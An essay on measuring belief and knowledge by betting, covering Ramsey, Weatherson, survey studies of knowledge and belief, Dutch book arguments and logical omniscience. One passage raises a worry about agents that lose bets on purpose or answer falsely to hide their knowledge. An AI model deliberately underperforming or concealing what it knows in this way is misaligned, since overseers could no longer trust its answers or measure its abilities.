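In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey turned Kant's betting test into a way to measure belief. He proposed to measure a belief by how far the person would act on it, rather than by how strongly they feel it, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. He thought the old method of finding the lowest odds a person will accept was basically sound. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a modern version. A unit bet on a claim pays £1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. An agent has credence *x* in the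 claim if it would pay up to £*x* for the bet and would sell the bet for £*x* or more. On this scale, duck_master would have paid up to about 97.6 pence for a unit bet on 1 + 1 = 2.

Ramsey saw that money is an imperfect unit, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. Someone with $50,000 might stake $40 to win $1 but refuse to stake $40,000 to win $1,000, although the odds are the same. If the value of money grows with the logarithm of a person's wealth, as economists often assume, the small bet is worth taking at a credence of at least about 97.6%, while the large one requires about 98.8%. Ramsey therefore let the prizes be anything the agent values.

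He also pointed out that people reveal their credences without a bookmaker. Suppose a traveller at a fork takes the road that seems right, and then sees someone across the fields who could confirm it. The less sure the traveller is, the further it is worth walking to ask. If arriving at the right place is worth *g* more than the wrong one, and the traveller would take at most *c* worth of trouble to ask, then their credence in the chosen road is 1 − *c*/*g*. For example, someone who would take at most £1 worth of trouble to protect £40 has a credence of 97.5%.

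"Truth and Probability" treated these numbers as a rough psychological theory of how people act. Three years later, in "Probability and Partial Belief", Ramsey instead treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are). Ramsey had already noted in 1926 that a clever bettor could exploit anyone whose odds broke the laws of probability, an early form of the Dutch book argument.

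### How long the odds must be

duck_master asked for a "very high" implied probability without giving a figure. Suppose the threshold is 40 to 1, the odds that duck_master offered on 1 + 1 = 2. An agent who holds 28 independent facts at exactly those odds passes the betting test for each of them. But the probability that all 28 are true is (40/41)²⁸, or about 50%, so the agent should accept no more than even odds on the whole set. Even two such facts are too many, since (40/41)² is about 95.2%, which corresponds to odds of less than 20 to 1.

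Closure therefore fails, because "all 28 are true" follows from the 28 facts together. Limits on computation don't cause this failure, since joining 28 sentences with "and" takes no skill, and an agent that could instantly multiply any two numbers would be just as unsure of the whole set. But the threshold does not prevent the kind of omniscience that makes mathematics a problem. If *q* follows from *p* alone, then *q* is at least as probable as *p*, so a coherent agent who would bet at 40 to 1 on *p* would do the same on *q*, even if the proof is long and no one has found it.

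A stricter threshold only postpones the problem:

| Odds required | Implied probability | Most independent facts that are still more likely than not to be all true |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 1 | 95% | 13 |
| 40 to 1 | 97.6% | 28 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 693 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 693,147 |

These figures assume that errors on different facts are independent, but often they are not. If duck_master were tired, for example, they might get many sums wrong at once. If 28 sums could only be wrong together, the probability that all are right would still be 40/41. At the other extreme, if at most one could be wrong, it would be 1 − 28/41, or about 32%.

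Some philosophers accept that closure fails here. They point to the author of a long history book who stands by every sentence but admits in the preface that the book must contain some mistakes. This attitude seems reasonable, and someone who is 40-to-1 sure of each answer in a quiz shouldn't bet at 40 to 1 on a perfect score. But it is harder to accept that someone could know each of the 28 answers, put them together, and still not know that they are all right. The same would apply to a 28-step proof if a mathematician could know every step and be no more than 50% sure of the whole proof.

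Lotteries raise a different problem for the betting test. Suppose a million people each buy one ticket in a fair lottery with one winner. Before hearing the result, each should be willing to bet at up to 999,999 to 1 that their own ticket has lost. All but one of them would be right, so by the betting test they know they have lost. But most of us would say that a ticket holder doesn't know this until the result comes out. Readers can then learn it from a newspaper that prints the winning number, even if the newspaper misprints numbers more than one time in a million.

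Roulette gives an example with odds much closer to duck_master's. On a wheel with 38 pockets, the odds against the ball landing on 28 are 37 to 1, which implies a probability of about 97.4% that it will miss. duck_master's limit for 1 + 1 = 2 was about 97.6%. Nobody watching the wheel spin knows that the ball will miss 28, but almost everybody knows that 1 + 1 = 2, so something other than the odds must explain the difference.

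The lottery problem also arises in mathematics. About one in 230 of the numbers with a hundred digits is prime. Someone who sees such a number, chosen at random, and only counts its digits should bet at around 200 to 1 that it is not prime. If it isn't, the betting test implies that they know this mathematical fact, even though the test was supposed to rule out knowledge in cases like this.

As these examples show, a threshold of 40 to 1 lets in things that nobody knows, but raising it soon excludes ordinary knowledge. Most people know what they had for breakfast, but hardly any of them would bet on it at a billion to one, which means risking ten million dollars to win a cent. They may have mixed up today with yesterday, and one such mistake in a billion mornings would be enough to make the bet a bad one.

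### Bets that take knowledge away

The philosopher Brian Weatherson argues that no single threshold is right, because how sure an agent must be to know something depends on what is at issue for that agent. The main example in *Interests* (Weatherson 2024) is a quiz game. Last night Anisa read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, which is true. Today she sees two sentences on a board, "Two plus two equals four" in red and "The Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415" in blue. She must choose a colour and say whether the sentence in that colour is true, and she wins $50 if she is right. She chooses blue, says "true", and wins.

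Her choice seems irrational. Books contain mistakes and memories fail, so she took a small risk when a safer option offered the same prize. But if she knew the date, she knew that both plays would win, and either choice was fine. Weatherson concludes that she knew the date the night before but not while playing the game.

A supernatural visitor offers Blaise, who read the same book, a bet with much higher stakes. If the battle took place in 1415, an infant somewhere will get one second of pure joy. If it did not, all of humanity will suffer for eternity. Blaise accepts because he thinks he knows the date and can't bear to deprive the infant of that joy. Almost everyone would say he did something terribly wrong.

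Weatherson (2012), in *Knowledge, Bets and Interests*, gives a reason to connect such choices with knowledge. Alice is in a casino, holding a token worth $1,000. The ball in roulette is going to land on 28, so she will win $1,000 if she puts the token on that number and nothing if she puts it in her pocket. If Alice could rely on both of these facts, she should place the bet, but with a 1 in 38 chance of winning, it would be foolish. According to Weatherson, she cannot rely on them because she doesn't know the first, and in general people may take something for granted in a decision if and only if they know it. Blaise would be right to accept the bet if he could take the date of the battle for granted. Since he would be wrong to accept, he doesn't know the date.

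A rule about odds covers both cases. Suppose a risky choice gains *G* if *p* is true and loses *L* if *p* is false, compared with playing safe. The risk is worth taking only if the probability of *p*, divided by the probability that *p* is false, is greater than *L*/*G*. If *p* isn't that probable, Weatherson says, the agent does not know *p*. In Blaise's case, *L* is enormous. In Anisa's case, *L* is only $50, but *G* is zero because the blue sentence pays no more than the red one, so the risk isn't worth taking if there is any doubt about *p*.

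So the view concerns long odds, even when the stakes are low. Weatherson's example is Darja, who has read that Franz Ferdinand was assassinated on June 28, 1914. She can win $50 by giving the date, and the rules let her look it up first. If looking it up costs her a cent's worth of effort, then answering from memory, compared with looking it up, gains her one cent if she is right and loses her $49.99 if she is wrong. That is a bet at 4,999 to 1. She is like Ramsey's traveller, but with a very short walk to the person who knows the way. Weatherson accepts that Darja doesn't know the date if she isn't sure enough to take that bet. One odd result is that, in some situations, people who carry a phone may know less than they would if they had left it at home.

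Weatherson also counts questions that people merely wonder about. On his view, someone knows *p* only if taking *p* for granted would not change the rational answer to any question that interests them. This explains why a lottery ticket holder who is thinking about the exact probability of losing doesn't know that the ticket lost. The rational answer is 999,999 in a million, but taking it for granted that the ticket lost would change that answer to 1.

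Weatherson grants that every account of Anisa has an awkward consequence. One could say that she never knew the date, even while reading the book, or that there was nothing wrong with her choice. As he reads the literature, most philosophers who write on such cases hold instead that she knew the date throughout and was still irrational to act on it. An offer from a game show does not change her evidence about a medieval battle, so it is hard to see how it could affect what she knows.

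Philosophers who hold knowledge fixed in this way have to explain why her choice was a mistake, and credences explain it well. Suppose Anisa is 99% sure that the organizers will pay, 99.9% sure of the date, and almost certain that two plus two is four. The red sentence is then worth about $49.50 to her and the blue one about $49.45, so red is better by about five cents whether or not she knows the date. Blaise should refuse for the same reason, since even a tiny chance of eternal suffering for everyone outweighs a second of joy. On this account, knowing something is different from having the credence needed for a particular bet, and there is no reason for a single threshold to serve both.

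Weatherson replies that this leaves knowledge with no role. Someone who declined Blaise's bet would have to say that the battle took place in 1415 but might not have, which sounds like a contradiction. Blaise would know that accepting the bet would turn out for the best, yet he would be wrong to accept it because of how it might turn out.

He also changes the blue sentence to "Thirteen times seventeen equals two hundred and twenty one". The rational play is still the red sentence, because two plus two is the easier sum. If mathematical truths must have probability 1, this is a strong objection, because both sentences then have the same probability and a difference in probability cannot explain why red is the better play. Ordinary players, however, are less sure of 13 × 17 than of 2 + 2, and would bet accordingly. If a theory of credence could allow for that, the explanation would work for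 arithmetic as well as for Agincourt. The objection is therefore weaker against fixed knowledge than against combining it with the assumption that credences are coherent, which makes bettors logically omniscient.

Surveys of ordinary speakers do not settle the matter. Researchers often use a story about a couple who wonder whether their bank will be open on Saturday, and vary how much depends on it. Moruzzi, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, had such stories translated into 14 languages and found at every site that the stakes made no difference to whether people ascribed knowledge. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* covers 17 populations in 11 countries. When people were told what evidence the character had and asked whether the character knew, the stakes again had no detectable effect. When they were asked how much evidence the character would need in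 order to know, they required more if the stakes were higher. *The stakes effect* describes the experimental data as "inconclusive at best". These results also bear only indirectly on Weatherson's version, which concerns odds instead of stakes. He reports no clear intuition about whether Anisa or Darja knows, and argues only from what they ought to do.

If Weatherson is right, offering someone a bet can change whether they know. Someone who knows what they had for breakfast could lose that knowledge when Omega offers a billion to one, and regain it when Omega leaves. Their refusal would show that they don't know while the offer stands, but not that they didn't know before. If the defenders of fixed knowledge are right, a refusal shows only that the person's credence is too low for that bet, and they may still know the fact. On either view, a refusal at very long odds is poor evidence that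 the person didn't know before the offer.

### Right answers without confidence

The answering test and the betting test can give opposite results. In 1966, the philosopher Colin Radford described Jean, who is certain that he doesn't know any English history. When he is asked for dates, such as when Queen Elizabeth I died, he gets many right, though he feels he is only guessing. He is surprised, and concludes that he knew some English history after all. Jean passes the answering test, but he would hardly have bet 40 to 1 on what felt like a guess.

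Radford thought Jean knew the date without believing it, which contradicts the usual view that knowledge requires belief. Many philosophers replied that Jean's case was too unclear to decide anything. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, put the question to people on the University of Wisconsin at Madison campus. In their version, Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of the queen's death to a friend a few hours earlier. The last question asks for that date, and when she reaches it, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, cannot recall the answer, decides she has to guess, and correctly writes "1603".

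They wrote four more stories about characters whose thoughts or actions don't match their information. Each participant read one story and answered either whether the character *knew* the fact or whether the character *believed* it. Thirty people answered each version.

| Character | Said the character knows | Said the character believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate, who panics in the exam | 87% | 37% |
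| A driver who heads for a bridge after reading that it is closed | 67% | 50% |
| A professor who treats athletes as less able, despite good evidence that they are not | 63% | 23% |
| A woman who panics at a running tap after a horror film | 83% | 30% |
| A husband who denies his wife's obvious affair | 87% | 67% |
| All five together | 77% | 41% |

The gap was statistically significant for Kate, the professor and the woman at the tap, but not for the driver or the husband. In two control stories, nearly all participants gave the expected answers, so they were willing to say "yes" or "no" to either question when the case was clear. When Kate wrote "1613", only 27% said she believed that date, so people were not denying belief merely because "know" would have been the better word. It fits less well that 77% said yes when asked whether Kate *thought* the queen died in 1603. Myers-Schulz and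 Schwitzgebel suggest that some people took "think" to mean "guess" or "suspect".

They explain the pattern with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's view that "know" describes a capacity to get things right and "believe" describes a tendency. Kate has the capacity to produce the date because it is stored in her memory, but for the moment she lacks the tendency to rely on it. The answering test is closer to a test of capacity, and the betting test to a test of tendency, so on this account the two tests should give different results for Kate.

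Equating knowledge with a capacity is risky, though, because duck_master had the capacity to work out 384384 × 20201 all along. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel reduce this risk by suggesting that the information must be stored somewhere and available to guide action. That would exclude the product duck_master had yet to work out. But a purely behavioural definition was meant to avoid appealing to what is stored in the agent.

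Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, agree that Kate knows the date, but argue that she believes it too. They distinguish consciously endorsing a thought from having information available to the mind. People believe that 7 + 5 = 12 in the second sense even when asleep, and this is the sense that matters for knowledge. Kate still has the belief, but her panic masks it, just as careful packing can stop a glass from breaking when something hits it, even though the glass is still fragile.

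They first asked 35 people both questions about Kate, and 18 of them, just over half, said she knew but did not believe. This confirmed the original result with a stronger design, since the same people answered both questions. Then they reworded the question, asking whether Kate still believed the date "in the sense that she still held the information in her mind". This time, 28 of 46 people, or 61%, said she both knew and believed, and only 9 said she knew without believing.

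The new wording nearly tells participants what to count as belief. Rose and Schaffer acknowledged this worry and tried a subtler method. They added a student, Dave, who had also studied but was sleeping through the exam, and asked whether Dave believed the date before asking the plain question about Kate. The most common response was still that Kate both knew and believed, but its share fell to 47%. The evidence suggests that "believe" has more than one ordinary sense, and that people deny Kate belief in only one of them. It doesn't show that everyone who ascribes knowledge also ascribes some kind of belief. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, concluded from four further studies that this view should not be the default.

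None of these experiments asked about bets, but Kate would presumably have turned down long odds on 1603, whichever sense of "believe" is right. The betting test therefore misses knowledge that most participants said she had. One could repair the test by asking what Kate would bet if nothing were interfering with her memory, but then one has to decide what counts as interference. Panic seems to count. If the lack of a pencil also counted, duck_master would have known the product on waking, because only the missing pencil kept them from betting on it.

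Someone can also pass the betting test but fail the answering test, because a bet has to state the claim. A person who could not name the prime factors of 1591 might soon accept a bet that they are 37 and 43, much as the slave boy agreed once Socrates had pointed to the diagonal.

### What else a bet depends on

Betting has serious faults even as a measure of credence alone. Ramsey knew that a person may be especially eager or reluctant to bet, and that the offer of a bet may change the person's opinion. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek developed such objections in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) and argued that credences cannot simply be dispositions to bet.

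An agent who disapproves of gambling might refuse every bet, even one on 1 + 1 = 2, and would then know nothing by the betting test. Someone who enjoys gambling might accept bad odds and seem more confident than they are. Eriksson and Hájek also imagine a monk who is surer of some things than of others but has no preferences between outcomes, including between winning and losing a bet. Ramsey's method of replacing money with whatever the agent values does not help here, because the monk does not value any outcome more than another. Eriksson and Hájek propose treating credence as a basic notion that behaviour may give evidence about but does not define.

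Offering a bet can also change the credence that the examiner wants to measure. If a stranger offers an agent generous odds that it will rain tomorrow, the agent may wonder what the stranger has heard. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, make the general point that whether an agent would accept a bet depends on its credence when offered the bet, which may differ from its credence now.

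In mathematics, this happens even if the offer carries no information. duck_master has no reason to check that 384384 × 20201 = 7764941184 until someone offers a bet on it. If a lot of money is at stake, they would be foolish not to do the multiplication, and after ten minutes they might accept odds they would have refused at first. Higher stakes make more calculation worthwhile, so a heavy bet is especially likely to create the knowledge it was meant to detect. The examiner could demand an immediate reply, but would then have to choose a time limit, as in the answering test.

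All these faults arise because a bet depends on what the agent wants as well as on what it believes. Flint's worry about agents that lose bets on purpose is an extreme case. Raising the prizes won't help if such an agent expects to gain more by hiding its knowledge. The agent could also give wrong answers to direct questions, so the answering test is no more reliable. Flint therefore wanted a definition that would let an observer look directly at an agent's internals, though he conceded that this might be impossible.

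## Why coherent bets require certainty about every theorem

Suppose that an agent is honest, doesn't mind gambling and values each extra dollar equally, so that its bets reveal its credences exactly. The betting test still has a problem if we also require the agent's credences to obey the laws of probability. There are three basic laws:

1. No credence is below 0.
2. A logical truth has credence 1.
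3. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the two credences.

The best-known argument for these laws comes from Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. It again uses unit bets, but here they are tickets that pay $1,000 instead of £1. An agent with credence 0.6 in a claim will buy or sell a ticket on it for $600.

Suppose an agent breaks the third law. Its credence is 0.3 that a football team will win tonight and 0.4 that it will draw, but only 0.5 that it will win or draw. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on a win for $300 and a ticket on a draw for $400, and buys from it a ticket on "win or draw" for $500, which leaves the agent $200 down. If the team wins or draws, the agent collects $1,000 on one of its tickets and pays out $1,000 on the "win or draw" ticket. If the team loses, no ticket pays anything. The agent therefore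 loses $200 whatever happens, which makes this set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general formula, and notes that the bookmaker reverses the bets if the credence in "win or draw" is too high. De Finetti also proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent whose credences obey the laws.

The same argument applies to arithmetic. Suppose that duck_master, before using the calculator, had seen the number 7764941184 and been 60% sure that it was 384384 × 20201. They would have sold a ticket for $600 that paid $1,000 if the number was right. The number is right in every possible world, so they would have been certain to lose $400, which makes this one sale a Dutch book. An agent with credence *x* in a theorem loses $1,000 × (1 − *x*) in the same way, so only a credence of 1 avoids a loss. At odds of 40 to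 1, duck_master's fair price for a ticket on 1 + 1 = 2 was about $975.61, and a bookmaker who bought one would have made $24.39.

Agents who miss a consequence of something they believe are also vulnerable to a Dutch book. Suppose *q* follows from *p*, but the agent hasn't noticed and has credence 0.9 in *p* and 0.5 in *q*. It pays $900 for a ticket worth $1,000 if *p* is true and sells the same kind of ticket on *q* for $500, which leaves it $400 down. If both claims are true, the payouts cancel, and if both are false, there are none. If only *q* is true, the agent loses another $1,000. It could make a profit only if *p* were true and *q* false, which is impossible.

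### Who can see the loss coming

The football bookmaker needed to know only the agent's prices, because the same bets make money however the match ends. To profit from the ticket on the product, a bookmaker also needs to know whether the number on it is correct. If the ticket had shown 7764941194, which is wrong, duck_master's price would still have been $600, but the bookmaker would have profited by selling the ticket instead of buying it. The loss is therefore certain only to someone who has done the multiplication. That person can take money from duck_master much as someone who has heard the result of a race can take money from someone who hasn't.

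Defenders of the argument often say that the real fault is inconsistency, and that the lost money is only a symptom. In the football case, the agent values a pair of tickets, one on a win and one on a draw, at $700, but values a single ticket on "win or draw" at $500, even though the pair and the single ticket pay exactly the same. The agent could discover this by reading the tickets. Similarly, duck_master values a ticket on the correct product at $600, even though the ticket always pays the same as a $1,000 note. But duck_master would have to multiply to discover this.

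The comparison with a race is also imperfect, because the result of a race is new information, whereas the product follows from rules that duck_master already knew. Someone who thinks that rational people respect everything their information implies could therefore call the credence of 0.6 irrational but excusable. Parikh similarly holds that incoherent belief is possible but unwise.

However, it seems harsh to call someone irrational for being unsure of a theorem. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) describes a student who has just learned to use truth tables and has to check the formula ((*p* → *q*) → *p*) → *p*. The formula is a logical truth, but the student is surely not irrational to be unsure of it at first, and to grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber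 (1983) compares not knowing the smallest prime above a million with not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds, and finds it absurd to count only the first as irrational.

Even if 0.6 was an irrational credence, it was still duck_master's credence. An examiner can infer it from the price of one ticket, assuming only that duck_master weighs the chance that the number is right against the chance that it is wrong. If the examiner also assumes that duck_master would make every other bet coherence requires, the examiner is again treating duck_master as logically omniscient. But if the examiner assumes no coherence at all, duck_master could be 60% sure that the number is right and 60% sure that it is wrong, and it would be hard to say what either bet meant.

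### A remote digit of pi

Leonard Savage, a statistician who had done much to develop the theory of credences and rational choice, raised the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

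Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10. A guess has a one in ten chance of being right, so it is worth $1. Computing the digit first guarantees the prize, which adds $9, so a sensible person computes it only if that costs less than $9. A coherent agent already has credence 1 in the right digit, so it would gain nothing by computing it.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) give a more dramatic example. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic puzzle by noon. With seconds left, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the solution on a note within easy reach. It is obviously rational for him to look at it. But the standard theory treats Watson as already certain of the solution, so it implies that even the slight effort of looking would be irrational.

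Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by allowing for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox.

### Worlds that the agent has not ruled out

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in the same year, in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability", that Savage's problem is "entirely general" and affects logical consequence as a whole. A Dutch book usually has to lose money in every logically possible world. Hacking's solution was to require a loss in every world that is possible as far as the agent can tell, and he called these worlds personally possible.

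Pettigrew, who develops this idea, calls a world personally possible for someone if nothing they have experienced or worked out has ruled it out. Before the multiplication, duck_master had not ruled out worlds in which the product was some other number. Selling the ticket for $600 would lose $400 if the number was right but gain $600 if it was wrong, so as far as duck_master could tell, a loss was not certain. After the multiplication, only worlds in which the number is right remain, so the sale is a sure loss and a credence of 0.6 becomes irrational.

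Pettigrew defends the change by asking why choosing a sure loss is irrational. Someone who backs a losing horse would have been better off not betting, but this doesn't make the bet irrational, because they couldn't rule out the worlds in which the horse won. According to Pettigrew, being rational means doing the best you can with limited resources and from a limited point of view. A choice is therefore irrational if some alternative is better in every world the agent hasn't ruled out.

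Pettigrew takes no position on the nature of worlds in which 384384 × 20201 is some other number. His theory requires only that each claim the agent considers is either true or false in each world, so we can treat a world as a list of truth values. Suppose an agent is thinking about a large number and has credences in three claims: that it ends in 0, that it ends in 5, and that it is divisible by 5. If they have noticed no connections between the claims, all eight combinations of truth values are open and any credences are allowed. When they notice that a number can't end in both 0 and 5, six combinations remain, and their first two credences must add up to at most 1. When they learn that a number is divisible by 5 exactly when it ends in 0 or 5, only three remain, and the third credence must equal the sum of the first two. The laws of probability therefore constrain the agent's credences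 gradually, as the agent does more logic.

An agent must still be certain of whatever is true in all its personally possible worlds. Pettigrew argues that this doesn't bring omniscience back, because a claim is true in all those worlds only when the agent's own thinking has ruled out every world in which it is false, which can't happen without the agent realizing it. This answer works because the worlds don't have to obey the laws of logic. For example, an agent may have ruled out every world in which it isn't raining and every world in which "if it is raining, the match is off" is false. Until the agent puts the two facts together, a world in which both are true and the match is on can still be possible for it.

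But then the theory seems to allow too much. Elga and Rayo say that anyone who understands the word "and" would be irrational to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. So we would like to require agents to respect obvious consequences but not remote ones. Elga and Rayo show that this is impossible if each agent has a single set of credences, because a chain of a thousand claims can lead to a remote consequence even when each claim obviously follows from the one before. If the agent's credence never falls from one claim to the next, its credence in the last must be at least as high as in the first, even though no one could see at a glance that the last follows from the first.

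Their own solution gives each agent several sets of credences, each coherent by itself, and lets the situation determine which set guides the agent's choices. For example, someone who can spell "dreamt" may be able to use that information when asked whether the word ends in "mt", but not when asked to find an English word that does.

Hacking's solution is also awkward for anyone who wants to define knowledge by bets. Pettigrew notes that Hacking came to identify the personally possible worlds with those in which everything the agent knows is true. An examiner who uses bets to find out what an agent knows cannot also use what it knows to decide which bets are coherent. Garber similarly objected that making coherence depend on the agent's knowledge of logic brings a philosophically difficult notion into the theory. Pettigrew avoids the word "knows" by referring to the worlds that the agent's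 experience and reasoning have ruled out. But an examiner would then have to find out how the agent had reasoned, and the betting test was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Learning a logical fact

Garber came to logical omniscience through a puzzle about scientific evidence. In 1915, Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour accepted that old evidence can support a new theory, but objected that the standard account of how credences change implies that it cannot, because if someone is already certain of *e*, their credence in a hypothesis *h* given *e* equals their credence in *h*.

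Garber answered that Einstein had learned something new, namely that the theory implied the old evidence. A logically omniscient scientist could never discover this, because they would see everything a theory implies as soon as they thought of it. To allow for such discoveries, Garber gave up the "scientific robot" with credences in every sentence of science. He compared his own version of the theory to a pocket calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem. One of these can be "*h* entails *e*", which is treated as a single unit with no internal structure. The calculator's logic allows that sentence to be either true or false, so the scientist can have any credence in it without risking a Dutch book.

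Garber adds one requirement to give the word "entails" some of its meaning: the probability that *h* is true, *h* entails *e*, and *e* is false must be zero. He proves that the scientist can still be uncertain about almost every entailment. In his numerical example, the scientist is certain of *e* and has these credences:

| | *h* entails *e* | *h* does not entail *e* |
|---|---|---|
| *h* is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
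| *h* is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The scientist's credence in *h* starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the scientist learns that *h* entails *e*, they discard the right-hand column, and their credence in *h* rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

With other numbers, the theory's probability would have fallen, so the example shows only that logical discoveries *can* support a theory. Garber left it to others to check whether Einstein's reasoning fits the model. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach of this kind can solve the puzzle about old evidence, and that the standard theory already has a simple solution.

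Garber's way of allowing uncertainty is enough for the multiplication case. duck_master can enter "384384 × 20201 = 7764941184" into the calculator as a single unit and give it a credence of 0.6. But they could do the same with "1 + 1 = 2", and coherence alone would give them no reason to be more confident in one than the other. Garber's scientist must also still be certain of every truth that a truth table can establish, and a full table for 40 basic sentences has more than a trillion rows.

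Garber's scientist updates by conditionalization, so the new credence in each claim is the old credence in it given what the scientist has learned. Pettigrew agrees with this method when the agent already had a credence in the fact it learns. For example, suppose duck_master is 60% sure that the product is 7764941184, and thinks a wrong number would have a one in ten chance of ending in the right digit. Multiplying the last digits, 4 and 1, shows that the last digit is right. The new credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 94%, and duck_master should raise the price of the ticket to about $940.

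Sometimes an agent learns a logical fact that it had never considered. In Pettigrew's example, someone has credence 1/4 in *A*, 2/3 in *B*, and 3/4 in "*A* or *B*", but has never asked whether *A* and *B* can be true together. These credences fit only one set of weights on the four possibilities: 2/12 for both, 1/12 for *A* alone, 6/12 for *B* alone, and 3/12 for neither. When the person learns that *A* and *B* are incompatible, they should drop the first possibility and scale up the other three weights to add up to 1. The credences become 1/10 in *A*, 3/5 in *B*, and 7/10 in "*A* or *B*". Pettigrew calls this superconditioning. He proves that a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against anyone who planned to update differently, by offering some bets before the discovery and some after it.

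### When ignorance is a fault

Even if people may be uncertain of anything they haven't worked out, Pettigrew argues that they can still be criticized for failing to work some things out. The argument uses a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. Someone who expects to learn something before making a decision, and to update by conditionalization, should expect to decide at least as well as they would without learning it. Pettigrew concludes that people ought to reason about a question when the expected gain outweighs the time and effort of thinking.

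This better explains what goes wrong when duck_master sells the ticket for $600. Their credence of 0.6 is reasonable, but selling without checking is foolish. If they sell right away, they expect to break even. If they multiply first, they see a 40% chance of finding that the number is wrong, in which case they can sell the ticket and keep the $600. If the number is right, they can refuse to sell. Multiplying first is therefore worth $240 to them, and it takes about ten seconds with a calculator. If the ticket paid only $1, multiplying would be worth 24 cents, and someone with only a pencil might reasonably not bother.

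On this view, the same ignorance can be irrational in one person and not in another. A logic teacher who has proved a law a hundred times has no excuse for doubting it, but a beginner might need half an hour to prove it. Pettigrew also doesn't need to say which contradictions are obvious and which are subtle, because the effort of reasoning varies by degrees. The view also helps with Elga and Rayo's chain, where each step may take only a second but a thousand steps take about 17 minutes, which may be more time than the answer is worth. However, estimating whether a calculation is worth doing is itself a calculation that takes effort, and this difficulty may be the kind of paradox that Savage feared.

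Pettigrew still requires logical omniscience of ideal agents, meaning those with no limits on computation or storage. Reasoning uses none of their limited resources, so by Good's theorem they should do all of it. They don't have to know every physical fact, because even an ideal agent has to use resources to make observations. By a version of Good's theorem for accuracy, agents can also expect learning to bring their credences closer to the truth. An ideal agent that cares about accuracy therefore has a reason to work out even theorems it will never bet on.

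### No algorithm is coherent about all of arithmetic

In Pettigrew's paper, the logical truths are those of propositional logic, and a truth table can settle any question about them in a finite number of steps. But *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that even a computer with unlimited time and memory could not have coherent credences in all the sentences of arithmetic.

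To see why, take the standard axioms for the whole numbers, known as Peano arithmetic, and assume that they are consistent. A sentence is provable if it follows from the axioms, and refutable if its negation does. Suppose that some program takes any sentence of arithmetic, always stops, and gives a credence as an exact fraction. Suppose also that these credences are coherent and that every axiom gets credence 1. Then:

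1. Every provable sentence gets credence 1. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so the credence that they are all true is 1, and whatever follows from them must be at least as probable.
2. Every refutable sentence gets credence 0, because its negation gets credence 1.
3. We can therefore build a second program, the *sorter*, which answers "yes" if the credence is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It always stops, answers "yes" to every provable sentence, and answers "no" to every refutable one. It may say either about sentences that the axioms leave open.

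But no such sorter can exist. If it did, we could write a program called Copycat that runs the sorter on the sentence "Copycat prints 'no'" and then prints the sorter's answer. (A standard technique lets programs refer to their own code, and arithmetic can describe what a program does.) The axioms are strong enough to verify any finite run of a program. If the sorter answers "yes", Copycat prints "yes", so the axioms refute the sentence and the sorter should have answered "no". If the sorter answers "no", Copycat prints "no", so the axioms prove the sentence and the sorter should have answered "yes". The sorter is wrong either way, much as Wolpert's devices are when asked whether their own answer is "no".

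*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) shows that, for a wide range of theories, allowing the sorter to abstain on sentences that the axioms leave open would not help. The result does not apply to some weaker theories, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication. An algorithm can correctly answer every question that the axioms of Presburger arithmetic settle.

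Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, compare two standards of coherence. The stricter one requires certainty about every truth of arithmetic, including truths that the axioms can't prove. Credences that meet it can be neither computed nor defined in the language of arithmetic. The more lenient standard requires certainty only about what is provable. Some credences that meet it can be defined, but not computed.

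The Copycat argument also gives a Dutch book against any program that assigns a credence to every sentence of arithmetic, whether or not the credences are coherent. If the program's credence in "Copycat prints 'no'" is above 1/2, the sentence is false, and the program will pay more than $500 for a worthless ticket. Otherwise the sentence is true, and the program will sell a ticket worth $1,000 for at most $500. This bookmaker doesn't need to know more mathematics than the program, because running the program and then Copycat shows which side to take.

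So if people reason by some algorithm, no amount of time per question would make them coherent about all of arithmetic. But duck_master didn't know the product because working it out takes time and effort, which was Savage's concern. The theorem doesn't explain this case, since it would hold even if thinking took no effort. Long multiplication always ends, so a program can easily assign the right credence, 0 or 1, to every claim that one particular number times another equals a third. The theorem is also about infinitely many sentences, and a finite agent considers only finitely many. For any finite list, some program gives coherent credences, because they could be stored in it in advance, though there may be no practical way to find out what they should be.

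Garrabrant and colleagues describe coherent credences as what a reasoner might reach after thinking forever. A program can still approach them by revising its credences as it computes. The credences described in *Logical Induction* (2016) become coherent only in the limit.

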